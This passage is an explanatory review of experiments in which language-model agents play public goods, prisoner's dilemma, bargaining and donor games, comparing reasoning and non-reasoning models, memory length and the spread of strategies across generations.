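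Models and people also differ in the sanctions they use. People assigned 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model assigned more rewards than punishments. Llama-3.3-70B gave about 17 rewards for each punishment. Among people, Gürerk found that each punishment received was associated with a rise of about 0.44 tokens in the person's next contribution, whereas rewards had no clear effect. When he let people choose between a group that could only reward and one with no sanctions, contributions in the reward-only group started fairly high and then declined.

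Rewards therefore probably did not sustain the models' contributions. One Llama-3.3-70B agent proposed rewarding everyone equally, which gives nobody a reason to contribute more. These agents might have contributed just as much without sanctions, but the experiment can't show this because almost all of them chose the sanctioning group.

### Reasoning in games played once

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same company. Its title comes from a 2012 study in which people who decided faster contributed more to a public good, a result researchers still dispute.

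In Li and Shirado's public goods game, four players have 100 points each and contribute all or nothing. The pot doubles and everyone shares it equally, so contributing 100 points returns 50 to the giver. Without any reasoning steps, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When they made it write out five or six steps of reasoning before answering, contributions fell by about 60 percent, and with fifteen steps it contributed in only a third of trials. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by about as much. However, that request also told the model to "consider the outcomes" and may have implied that its first answer was wrong, so reflection alone may not explain the drop.

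Li and Shirado then ran four pairs of models, 100 times per game. Besides the public goods game, the models played a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has no points and no say in the decision.

| Model | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated, public goods | Average gift, dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 | 50 |
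| o1 | 16 | 20 | 42 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 96 | 100 | 47 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 | 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96 | 93 | 32 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the drop varied widely. In the public goods game, it was 98 points for Google's models and 6 for Anthropic's. Only Anthropic's pair is the same model with reasoning switched on and off. The other pairs are separate models that Li and Shirado assume share much of their training, so reasoning may not be the only difference between them.

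Models without reasoning can defect too. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, and Tewolde and colleagues later found that other recent models of this kind also defect in one-shot games. Yet DeepSeek-V3 contributed over 14 of 20 tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' repeated game. This may be because it could influence later rounds, or because it could be rewarded and punished.

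Li and Shirado also tested whether models would spend points to punish. In one game, the model has given points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it can spend 6 points to remove 30 from that partner. GPT-4o did so in 13 percent of trials and o1 in 4 percent. In another, the model sees one player take points from another and can spend 6 points to punish the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98 percent of trials and o1 in 59 percent. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its ordinary counterpart in both games. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished less than their ordinary counterparts when they were the victims, but more when someone else was.

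### Mixed groups over ten rounds

Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four to see how the two kinds of model behave together. They tested all five possible mixtures, with 100 runs of ten rounds for each. The agents did not know how many rounds they would play.

When all agents contribute fully, their group gains 400 points per round compared with keeping all the points, or 4,000 over ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. Both figures appear to measure this gain. The o1 groups contributed only about 20 percent of the time throughout, so they missed more than four fifths of the possible gain.

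A free-rider earns more than the contributors in its group. If three agents contribute and one doesn't, each contributor finishes the round with 150 points and the free-rider with 250, whereas full cooperation gives everyone 200. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents they played with, but groups with more o1 agents earned less in total.

The models also influenced each other. In groups of two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents, GPT-4o initially contributed 95 percent of the time and o1 20 percent. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 more, until the gap had almost closed. The overall contribution rate fell from 57.5 percent to below 50 percent because GPT-4o's rate fell more than o1's rose.

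### Why would reasoning reduce contributions?

One explanation is that reasoning helps a model find the dominant action, which is to keep its points because that earns more whatever the others do. A quick answer may instead reflect the helpfulness that companies train into chat models. GPT-4o contributed far less when it wrote out its steps, even though it received no new training, which supports this explanation.

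But calculating the dominant action affects a model's choice only if the model aims to maximize its own points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could presumably do this simple calculation, yet it still contributed in 93 percent of trials with extended thinking. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't play like a purely selfish agent either. It never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but it gave away 28 of its 100 points in the dictator game, where a selfish player would give nothing. As a responder in the ultimatum game, its minimum acceptable offer averaged 22 points, although a selfish responder would accept any positive offer.

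The rival explanation is that training teaches reasoning models to act in their own interest. Companies train these models on many problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. A prisoner's dilemma resembles a textbook problem, and the usual textbook answer is to defect. Li and Shirado instead trace reasoning techniques back to programs that beat human experts at poker, where one player's gain is always another's loss, and suggest that reasoning models may have inherited a competitive tendency. They offer this only as a possibility, and the connection between poker programs and today's language models seems loose.

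*More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) provides better evidence for the training explanation. It studies agents that lose nothing by helping one another, so withholding help is not a dominant action. Yet OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote privately about withholding and bargaining, and used terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times, although the setting had no market. A habit of treating others as rivals would explain this better than a correct calculation of payoffs.

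*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports another result that fits, though less clearly. It tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, with reasoning switched off. The model's cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma fell from 99 percent when it could see one past round to 25 percent when it could see eighty. Llama-3.3-70B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, which are not reasoning models, stayed at or near 100 percent. GPT-OSS-20B's results varied widely between runs, and one model is not enough evidence that reasoning training was the cause.

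Differences between companies also suggest that training affects cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models from seven companies, including in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Anthropic's models cooperated 69 to 72 percent of the time, and Google's 8 to 57 percent.

Newer reasoning models cooperate or free-ride depending on their partner. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91 percent of the time with partners playing a generous strategy and 18 percent with partners playing an extortionate one. They also cooperated every time in a game where cooperating was in their own interest too, while the ordinary models did not. These results show that the models understand the payoffs and respond to their partners, but not whether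 they care about anyone else's points, since a selfish player can also gain by cooperating with a partner who reciprocates.

The two explanations are compatible. Training may determine how much weight a model gives its own score, and reasoning may then make it better at raising that score. This would explain both Claude's small drop and Gemini's near-total one.

### Agents that always contribute

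If GPT-4o contributes less alongside free-riders, committed contributors might have the opposite effect. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested this by adding simple programs that contribute everything in every round. Each ten-member group included zero, one or two of these programs, and the other members ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3. They also varied whether agents saw each member's contribution or only the average, and whether agents knew the game would last ten rounds. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 108 sessions.

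Each agent starts with 10 tokens and chooses what share of its current wealth to contribute. The pot triples, so each token returns 0.3 to its giver, and agents carry their earnings into the next round. If every agent contributed everything every round, each would have about 590,000 tokens after ten rounds.

Without fixed cooperators, agents typically contributed about 55 percent of their wealth at first, and in the researchers' statistical model that share then fell by about 3 percentage points per round. With one fixed cooperator the share barely fell, and with two it rose by about 1 point per round. Showing everyone's individual contributions helped about as much as adding one fixed cooperator.

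Hu and colleagues argue that the fixed cooperators did not make the other agents more generous. With two fixed cooperators in the group, agents underestimated what others would contribute by an additional 5 points, and their own contributions fell about 4 points further relative to those expectations. But a gap of this kind would arise even if the agents did not change their behaviour. Suppose the eight ordinary agents each contribute half their wealth, with or without fixed cooperators. Once the two fixed cooperators contribute everything, the nine other members of any ordinary agent's group contribute 61 percent on average, 11 points more than that agent does. The two reported effects add up to 9 points, so they are poor evidence of greater selfishness.

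To test whether the cooperation would last, the researchers told each agent after the tenth round that it would play once with nine new strangers, and removed its history except for a short summary of its beliefs. Agents that had played with fixed cooperators did not contribute significantly more than the rest. The only exception was GPT-4.1 after games with two fixed cooperators and visible contributions. This difference could be due to chance, given how many combinations the researchers compared.

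Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with a norm without adopting it. The test is harsh, because the models' weights never changed and a norm could persist only through the summary. Agents who play once with strangers also can't influence later rounds, so even a person who cooperates only when others do might contribute less. Which model was used predicted these final contributions better than the agents' experience did. DeepSeek-V3 contributed about 4 of 10 tokens, Gemini-2.5-Flash considerably more, and GPT-4.1 very little.

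## What happens when the same agents meet repeatedly or must divide a gain?

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player, because a partner who loses out in one round can retaliate in the next. Language-model agents often cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in some experiments much more than people do. But models differ in how they treat a partner who defects, and many cooperate less when they can see more of the earlier rounds. GPT-4 did badly when the players also had to settle who would get the larger share of a gain.

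### Why repetition can make cooperation rational

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability δ, and that one of them plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for the rest of the game.

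A partner who always cooperates with this player expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). A partner who defects straight away earns 3 in the first round and at most 1 in each later round, which adds up to 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. A player who defects gains one point now and loses one point in every later round, so defecting has no net benefit if the players can expect at least one more round on average.

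Tit-for-tat is a milder form of retaliation. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. This simple rule beat far more elaborate ones in the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*). A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates again earns 3 and then 0 instead of 2 and 2, so with these payoffs the threshold is again one half. But one accidental defection can start a long exchange of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players. A variant called generous tit-for-tat therefore forgives a defection 10 percent of the time.

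When agents know which round is last, they face no threat of later punishment in that round, because δ is effectively zero. Cooperation then breaks down in the preceding rounds too, by the backward reasoning described earlier.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, even when the game has no known end. If δ is 0.9, two grim-trigger players expect 20 points each, and two players who always defect expect 10 each. When a grim-trigger player meets a defector, the first expects 9 and the second 12. Each player does best by matching the other, as in a stag hunt. Repetition therefore turns part of the cooperation problem into a coordination problem, in which each player has to expect the other to cooperate.

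### GPT-4 and a partner that defects once

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 and four other models play many kinds of two-player game for ten rounds each. They compared each model's score with what it would have earned if both players had acted in its favour. GPT-4 earned 87 percent of that maximum in games resembling the prisoner's dilemma and 80 percent in those resembling the Battle of the Sexes. The main findings first appeared in a 2023 preprint, and all five models are now old.

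In the prisoner's dilemma they examined most closely, each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 10 and the other player nothing. When GPT-4 played against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, it cooperated in the first round and then defected in every remaining one. Rewording the prompt, changing the order of the options and using dollars instead of points made little difference.

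GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting for nine rounds against a partner that kept cooperating. Forgiving the partner immediately would have earned GPT-4 only 72 points, but would have raised the two players' combined total from 100 to 154. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance exactly what the partner program would do, it defected from the start, which earns 95. Its refusal to forgive is therefore hard to distinguish from exploiting a partner that never retaliates.

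In game theory, a player who knows a game will last ten rounds and reasons backward from the last one defects from the start. GPT-4 cooperated in round one, so its later defection doesn't seem to come from this reasoning. Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when they varied the chance of another round, whereas people often cooperate more when they are likely to meet again.

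GPT-4 became more forgiving when Akata and colleagues told it, in one extra sentence, that the other player sometimes made mistakes. It then resumed cooperation in round three. People respond to the same information in a similar way.

### More cooperative than people

Other models cooperate too much. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, including against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Overall, the three models cooperated more than people had in comparable experiments. Cooperating with a random opponent gains a player nothing, because the opponent's moves don't depend on the player's.

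More recent open models show a similar tendency. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared such models with people in two versions of the repeated game. In one, two agents with memory played each other throughout. In the other, they told an agent that its opponent would change between rounds, and those opponents had no memory. The models generally cooperated more than people did, and the gap was widest with changing opponents, where people cooperated 28.5 percent of the time and several models exceeded 80 percent.

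Direct reciprocity doesn't explain these models' cooperation, because a partner they won't meet again can't return the favour. They may cooperate because training made them habitually helpful, or they may have failed to account for the change of partner. Either way, high cooperation in a repeated game doesn't show that an agent understands why repetition matters. The strongest evidence of conditional cooperation comes from the newer reasoning models described earlier, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which nearly always cooperated with generous partners and rarely with extortionate ones.

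### Tournaments against classic strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros tested whether models adjust to the chance of meeting again. They placed agents from OpenAI and Google among ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and random play. Six of the seven tournaments began with 24 agents, two of each kind, and every agent played every other. High-scoring kinds then gained copies and low-scoring kinds lost them, and this process ran for five phases. The seventh was mainly between models from three companies.

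The researchers told the models to maximize their total score and told them the probability that the match would end after each round. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing. Against grim trigger, defecting gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round, so selfish players can again sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one half. This condition is met when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 percent, but not when it is 75 percent. The table shows how often each company's model cooperated.

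| Tournament | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% chance of ending | 63.1% | 80.9% | – |
| Older models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | – |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | – |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | – |
| Newer models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | – |
| Newer models, 10%, random player added in each phase | 84.4% | 87.3% | – |
| Three companies' models, 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

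The "newer" models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, with Claude 3 Haiku added in the last tournament. All three are small and now well out of date.

Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted its play in line with theory. In the 75 percent tournament, it almost stopped cooperating and grew from 2 of the 24 agents to 16. The other eight agents at the end played a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. GPT-4o-mini kept cooperating and had died out by the third phase.

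GPT-4o-mini unexpectedly cooperated more as further rounds became less likely, possibly because the matches were so short. These matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves were opening moves. An agent that opens by cooperating and retaliates later would show the same rise without changing its strategy.

In the tournament between companies, Claude 3 Haiku was the most willing to return to cooperation, both after a partner had exploited it and after it had exploited a partner. Each company's model started with four agents. Claude ended with five, Gemini with six and OpenAI's model with three. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe lasting differences of style, with Gemini "strategically ruthless" and OpenAI's models too trusting. They ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two surviving agents could easily be chance. The gap of more than 90 percentage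 points in the 75 percent tournament is less likely to be chance.

The models also wrote almost 32,000 explanations for their moves, many of which mention the time remaining or guess at the opponent's strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that reasoning drove the choices, but the reasoning isn't always sound. In one match with a 25 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini played against generous tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and defects only after its partner does. Gemini noted that its opponent had cooperated once and defected twice, inferred that more defection was likely, and defected. The opponent's defections must have been retaliation for Gemini's own defections in the first two rounds, but Gemini treated them as a sign of hostility.

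*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) also entered models in a tournament with classic strategies and found that the models won more, and by larger margins, as the number of rounds increased. If winning means outscoring the opponent, it is a poor measure of success in this game. Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments by scoring well with many different partners, even though it can never outscore an opponent in a match.

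### Strategies written in advance

Newer Chinese models also differ by company. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, asked four of them to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing moves one at a time. For each style of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. GPT-5.4 Mini translated all of them into code so the results would not depend on how well each model could program.

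The strategies then competed in simulated populations of twelve agents. Agents with higher scores were more likely to be copied, and each run continued until all twelve had the same attitude. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs with the plainest prompt in which all twelve ended up aggressive. In the last column, each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed by mistake.

| Model | Four agents of each attitude | Eight aggressive, two of each other | Four of each, with mistakes |
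|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 1 | 19 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 2 | 17 | 28 |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | 8 | 45 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 37 | 42 |

If strategy made no difference, aggressive agents would take over in 33 percent of runs from an equal start and in 67 percent when they began with eight of the twelve places. They took over much less often than that when agents made no mistakes, but about as often or more when mistakes were possible, probably because accidental defections led otherwise cooperative agents to retaliate against one another.

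In earlier runs with Western models, aggressive agents took over from an equal start 2 percent of the time each for Claude 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and 14 percent of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Western and Chinese averages are both 5 percent. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company matters more than the country, but notes that the Western strategies went through different translators.

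The company may matter less than this suggests, because the ranking changes with the prompt. When the prompt disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, DeepSeek's aggressive agents took over least often, in 13 percent of runs, while Qwen's rose from 1 percent with the plain prompt to 14 percent. A low figure also doesn't mean that a model's aggressive strategies were mild. Qwen's failed with the plain prompt because they were crude. They never cooperated, so its cooperative strategies retaliated and held them to little more than the 1 point per round that mutual defection gives.

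### When agents remember more

*The Memory Curse* reports that agents with longer records of past rounds sustained cooperation less well in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, even though agents need memory to retaliate against defection. Seven open models played copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 percent chance of continuing after each. The agents knew this chance and were told to maximize their long-run rewards. The researchers varied how many past rounds an agent could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times.

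The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveler's dilemma, and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a sum and the one who names less gains at the other's expense, so each is tempted to undercut. In a trust game, one player usually hands over money, the money grows, and the other player decides how much to return. The table gives cooperation rates for some of the combinations, with the models reasoning before each move.

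| Model and game | No past rounds | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0.0% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4% | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
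| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5.3% | 98.0% | 90.2% | 98.3% |

Agents with no record of past rounds seldom cooperated in the public goods and trust games, as theory predicts, because they couldn't respond to defections they couldn't see. Remembering a few rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, but longer records then often lowered it. Cooperation depended as much on the game as on the model. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated whenever the record covered at least one round.

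The proposed cause is that old defections stay in the prompt and draw the agent's reasoning toward the past. As records grew, the agents used fewer words about cooperation in their written reasoning, but words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common. In the combinations where cooperation survived, the agents wrote more about future benefits.

To separate the effect of a record's length from that of its content, the researchers gave trust-game agents 80 rounds of history but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so long prompts alone do not explain the collapse. But the recovery is not evidence of a fault in the agents' memory. An agent that sees a long record of a loyal partner has good reason to cooperate, and a tit-for-tat player would also respond to a better record.

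The researchers also trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose from 50 percent to nearly 100 percent in that game and from 35 to 100 percent in the trust game, on which it had not trained. They selected the training examples for their reasoning rather than their final choice, but 98 percent of the examples ended in cooperation, so the training may simply have taught the model to cooperate.

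Switching off step-by-step reasoning often helped. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9 percent of trust-game rounds when it reasoned and in all of them when it didn't. Yet even without reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's average reward in the same game, where full cooperation yields 10, fell from 9.9 to 4.4 as its history grew from 2 rounds to 80. Reasoning seems to make the problem worse in many cases, but it isn't the only cause.

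Cooperation fell even when only one agent had a long memory. When a trust-game agent with a 2-round history played one with an 80-round history, the agent with the longer history cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout.

### Agreeing on who gets more

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative outcome is obvious and gives both players the same payoff. Other games often have several ways to cooperate, each better for a different player. The Battle of the Sexes is a small bargaining problem of this kind. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. In the version that Akata and colleagues used, the player who gets their preferred event receives 10 points and the other receives 7. If they go to different events, both get nothing.

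People who play this game repeatedly often take turns getting their preferred option. The researchers paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so the two failed to agree in half the rounds. Over ten rounds, that gives GPT-4 50 points and its partner 35, whereas taking turns would have given each 85. The result held when the wording, labels and units of payment were changed.

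GPT-4 could recognize its partner's pattern but didn't use it to choose its own moves. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, it did so correctly from round five onward, and from round three when it was only observing the game. When they made it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from round five.

This prompt also helped with human partners. In an experiment, 195 people played ten rounds of each game against GPT-4, some against the ordinary version and others against the one that predicted first. In the Battle of the Sexes, the version that predicted first made the same choice as its partners more often, and those partners earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, it raised mutual cooperation slightly but had no detectable effect on people's scores. People were more likely to believe that this version was human.

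In real bargaining, parties make offers and promises, and games of silent choices leave much of this out. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson and colleagues (2024) had models negotiate in conversation. Cooperative bargaining was the hardest kind of task, and even the strongest models sometimes did worse than weaker opponents. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi and colleagues (2023) changed the board game Diplomacy so that countries could gain by investing in their people's welfare instead of conquest. Agents using the best models of the time achieved high total welfare, but an aggressive player could exploit them. Smith and colleagues (2025) reported on a 2024 contest in Concordia, a text-based simulation, where agents met unfamiliar partners in settings that included negotiation. The agents were least reliable when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

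## Are cooperative norms passed from one generation of agents to the next?

Cooperative norms are sometimes passed from one generation of agents to the next. The main experiment is the donor game that Vallinder and Hughes published in December 2024, in which agents handed down their strategies as written advice. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over ten generations in three runs out of five, while Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little and GPT-4o became less generous. It is hard to tell whether generosity spread because generous agents earned more or because newcomers tended to write more generous strategies than the ones they had read. In later experiments with other games, copying high earners often spread selfish play, while conventions that required no sacrifice spread easily.

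### Strategies as advice

Each generation has twelve agents, all running on the same model. Before the first round, each agent reads the rules and writes its strategy in one sentence. Whenever an agent is the donor, the software shows it that sentence, both players' holdings and part of the recipient's record, and asks how many units to give. After twelve rounds, the six agents with the most units stay on and six newcomers replace the others. The newcomers' prompt lists the survivors' strategies and final scores, and presents the strategies as advice from the best-performing half. The newcomers modify this advice to write their own strategies.

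This is enough for strategies to evolve. They vary because the software samples the model's words partly at random. Newcomers inherit strategies by reading them, and the strategies of low earners disappear.

Agents alternate between giving and receiving. Vallinder and Hughes's rule that no two agents meet twice can't be literally true for twelve agents over twelve rounds, because each has only eleven possible partners. They may mean that no agent gives to the same partner twice, which the alternating roles allow. An agent could then meet someone who had helped it earlier. But a donor sees only the recipient's latest gift, which will usually have gone to someone else, so agents have little opportunity for direct reciprocity.

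Because gifts are doubled, a group earns the most when every donor gives everything. Everyone starts with 10 units, so the first donors end the round with nothing and their recipients with 10 + 2 × 10 = 30. In round two, the agents with 30 units are the donors, and their partners end up with 60. In each later round, the recipients end up with twice what the previous recipients had, reaching 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units after round twelve. The other half of the group has nothing, so the average is 30,720. Receiving last is a large advantage unrelated to strategy, so Vallinder and Hughes run the game twice in each generation, let each agent receive last once, and rank the agents by their average score.

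Because gifts compound, differences in generosity produce much larger differences in wealth. The average agent would finish with about 394 units if every donor always gave half of its units, and about 3,480 if every donor always gave three quarters.

### Ten generations of gifts

Vallinder and Hughes ran each model five times, then ran the game again with a costly punishment option. A donor could spend some of its units to take away twice as many from the recipient.

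| Model | Resources over ten generations | Encounters with punishment | Effect of allowing punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Grew on average | 0.06% | Somewhat higher resources |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Weak growth at best, with several crashes | 14.29% | Much lower resources |
| GPT-4o | Declined slightly in all five runs | 1.65% | Little change |

Gemini's agents punished so often that they destroyed much of what they might have earned. Claude's improvement is harder to explain. Its agents punished in only 0.06 percent of encounters, or about four times in the roughly 7,200 encounters across five runs, which can't have had much direct effect. The threat of punishment may have mattered, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them too, or the improvement may have been chance.

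The strategies also changed. One first-generation Claude agent planned to "start with a moderate donation of 40%" and then give the average of the last three gifts it could see, but never less than 10 percent or more than 70. A tenth-generation Claude strategy opened with "a 62% donation", then took a weighted average of the last three gifts, added 19 percentage points and capped the result at 89 percent. If everyone followed this rule, gifts would reach the cap by about the third round. An agent that kept everything would then receive about a quarter of the next donor's units instead of 89 percent, so even a selfish agent would have a good reason to be generous.

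GPT-4o's strategies, by contrast, became less generous. One from the first generation opened with a gift of 20 percent, and one from the tenth with 6 percent. Strategies from all three models became more complicated, though not always usefully. The late Claude strategy included a bonus for the final 14 percent of rounds, which the agent could never apply because the agents didn't know how long the game would last.

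Claude's two failed runs had the least generous first generations, which gave 44 and 47 percent on average, compared with 50, 53 and 54 percent in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group whose initial cooperation falls below some threshold is bound to end in mutual defection. This is plausible for agents that match the gifts they see, because low gifts then lead to more low gifts.

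### Why punishing free riders takes second-order information

In the basic game, an agent can punish a free rider only by refusing to give, which looks like free-riding. Suppose Ann gives nothing to Bob because Bob gave nothing on his turn. If the next donor sees only that Ann gave nothing, Ann misses out on a gift because she enforced the norm.

In the simplest theoretical model that Vallinder and Hughes review, a gift raises an agent's image score, a refusal lowers it, and donors give only to agents whose score is high enough. This strategy resists free riders if qb > c, where c is the donor's cost, b is the recipient's benefit, and q is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's score. When the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up, b is 2c, so q only has to exceed one half.

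But the same strategy is vulnerable to agents who give to everyone, including free riders. Theorists call these indiscriminate givers second-order free riders because they leave punishment to others. As long as everybody is giving, they earn exactly as much as agents who discriminate, so they can become common by chance. Free riders can then return and benefit from their giving.

More robust norms allow for justified punishment: donors should refuse agents with a bad reputation, and doing so doesn't damage their own. To apply such a norm to Ann, the next donor needs second-order information, in this case how Bob had treated his own partner. The donors in the experiment have this information because they see the recipient's last gift, the previous gift by the agent who received it, and one more step back along the chain.

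When Vallinder and Hughes cut this record to a single step, Claude's cooperation still grew, but by less, and Gemini's no longer grew. This fits the theory, but they note that a longer record also gives agents more information about how generous the whole group is, which could explain the result too.

The late Claude strategy described above fits this second explanation better. Suppose a recipient gave 30 percent to its last partner. Under the strategy's weighted average, the recipient gets 9.5 percentage points less if that partner had given 10 percent than if it had given 60 percent. Under a norm of justified punishment, the recipient would get more in the first case, because the norm excuses low gifts to stingy partners. This agent, at least, seems to have used the chain to estimate how generous other agents were, not to judge whether their partners deserved what they got.

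### Did generosity spread because it paid?

Five runs are too few to establish a threshold. Even if first-generation gifts had no effect on the outcome, the two runs that failed would be the two with the least generous starts one time in ten. More runs would have been affordable, at about ten dollars each with Claude and nine cents with Gemini. A supplementary chart adds ten runs for Claude, but the comparison between models uses only five each.

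Even if generosity did grow, selection may not be the reason. In Claude's best run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in GPT-4o's best run they were often less generous. If a model tends to write strategies more generous than whatever advice it reads, gifts will grow over the generations even if generous agents earn no more than others. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and say that ruling it out would require comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population.

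The evidence for selection is weaker. The more generous agents survived in six of ten generations in the best Claude run and in two of ten in the best GPT-4o run. Six is close to the five expected by chance.

An experiment on a different task shows how to separate the two effects. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to groups of twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their standing instructions. When an agent ran out of money, the model created a replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory and never learned how the market paid them, so they could not adapt their own behaviour to the incentives.

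In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for the length of the output, it fell from 37 to 10 percent, because the instructions that spread led agents to write shorter working, which produced more mistakes. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without payments in which the software removed agents at random, and accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent. With ten runs, that rise could be chance, but if it is real, rewriting alone accounts for about half of the improvement in the first market. The same control could be used in the donor game, where selection could not be the cause if Claude's gifts kept growing when the six survivors were chosen at random.

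The ranking of the three companies may not hold for newer models either, although the evidence comes from another game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) is the source of the Western results given earlier for that game. When the models also criticized and rewrote their strategies, aggressive strategies took over from an equal start in 4 percent of runs for GPT-5.4 Mini, 21 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 27 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI, whose model ranked last in the donor game, did best here. But players in this game can repay a partner directly, and successful strategies spread as exact copies, so new agents don't have to interpret anyone's advice.

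### Selection within groups and between them

The survivors in the donor game come from a single group of twelve agents who all play one another, so generosity can spread by selection only if generous agents out-earn the others. That requires the group to treat them better. Where there are several groups, cooperation can also spread when cooperative groups do so well that outsiders copy their members.

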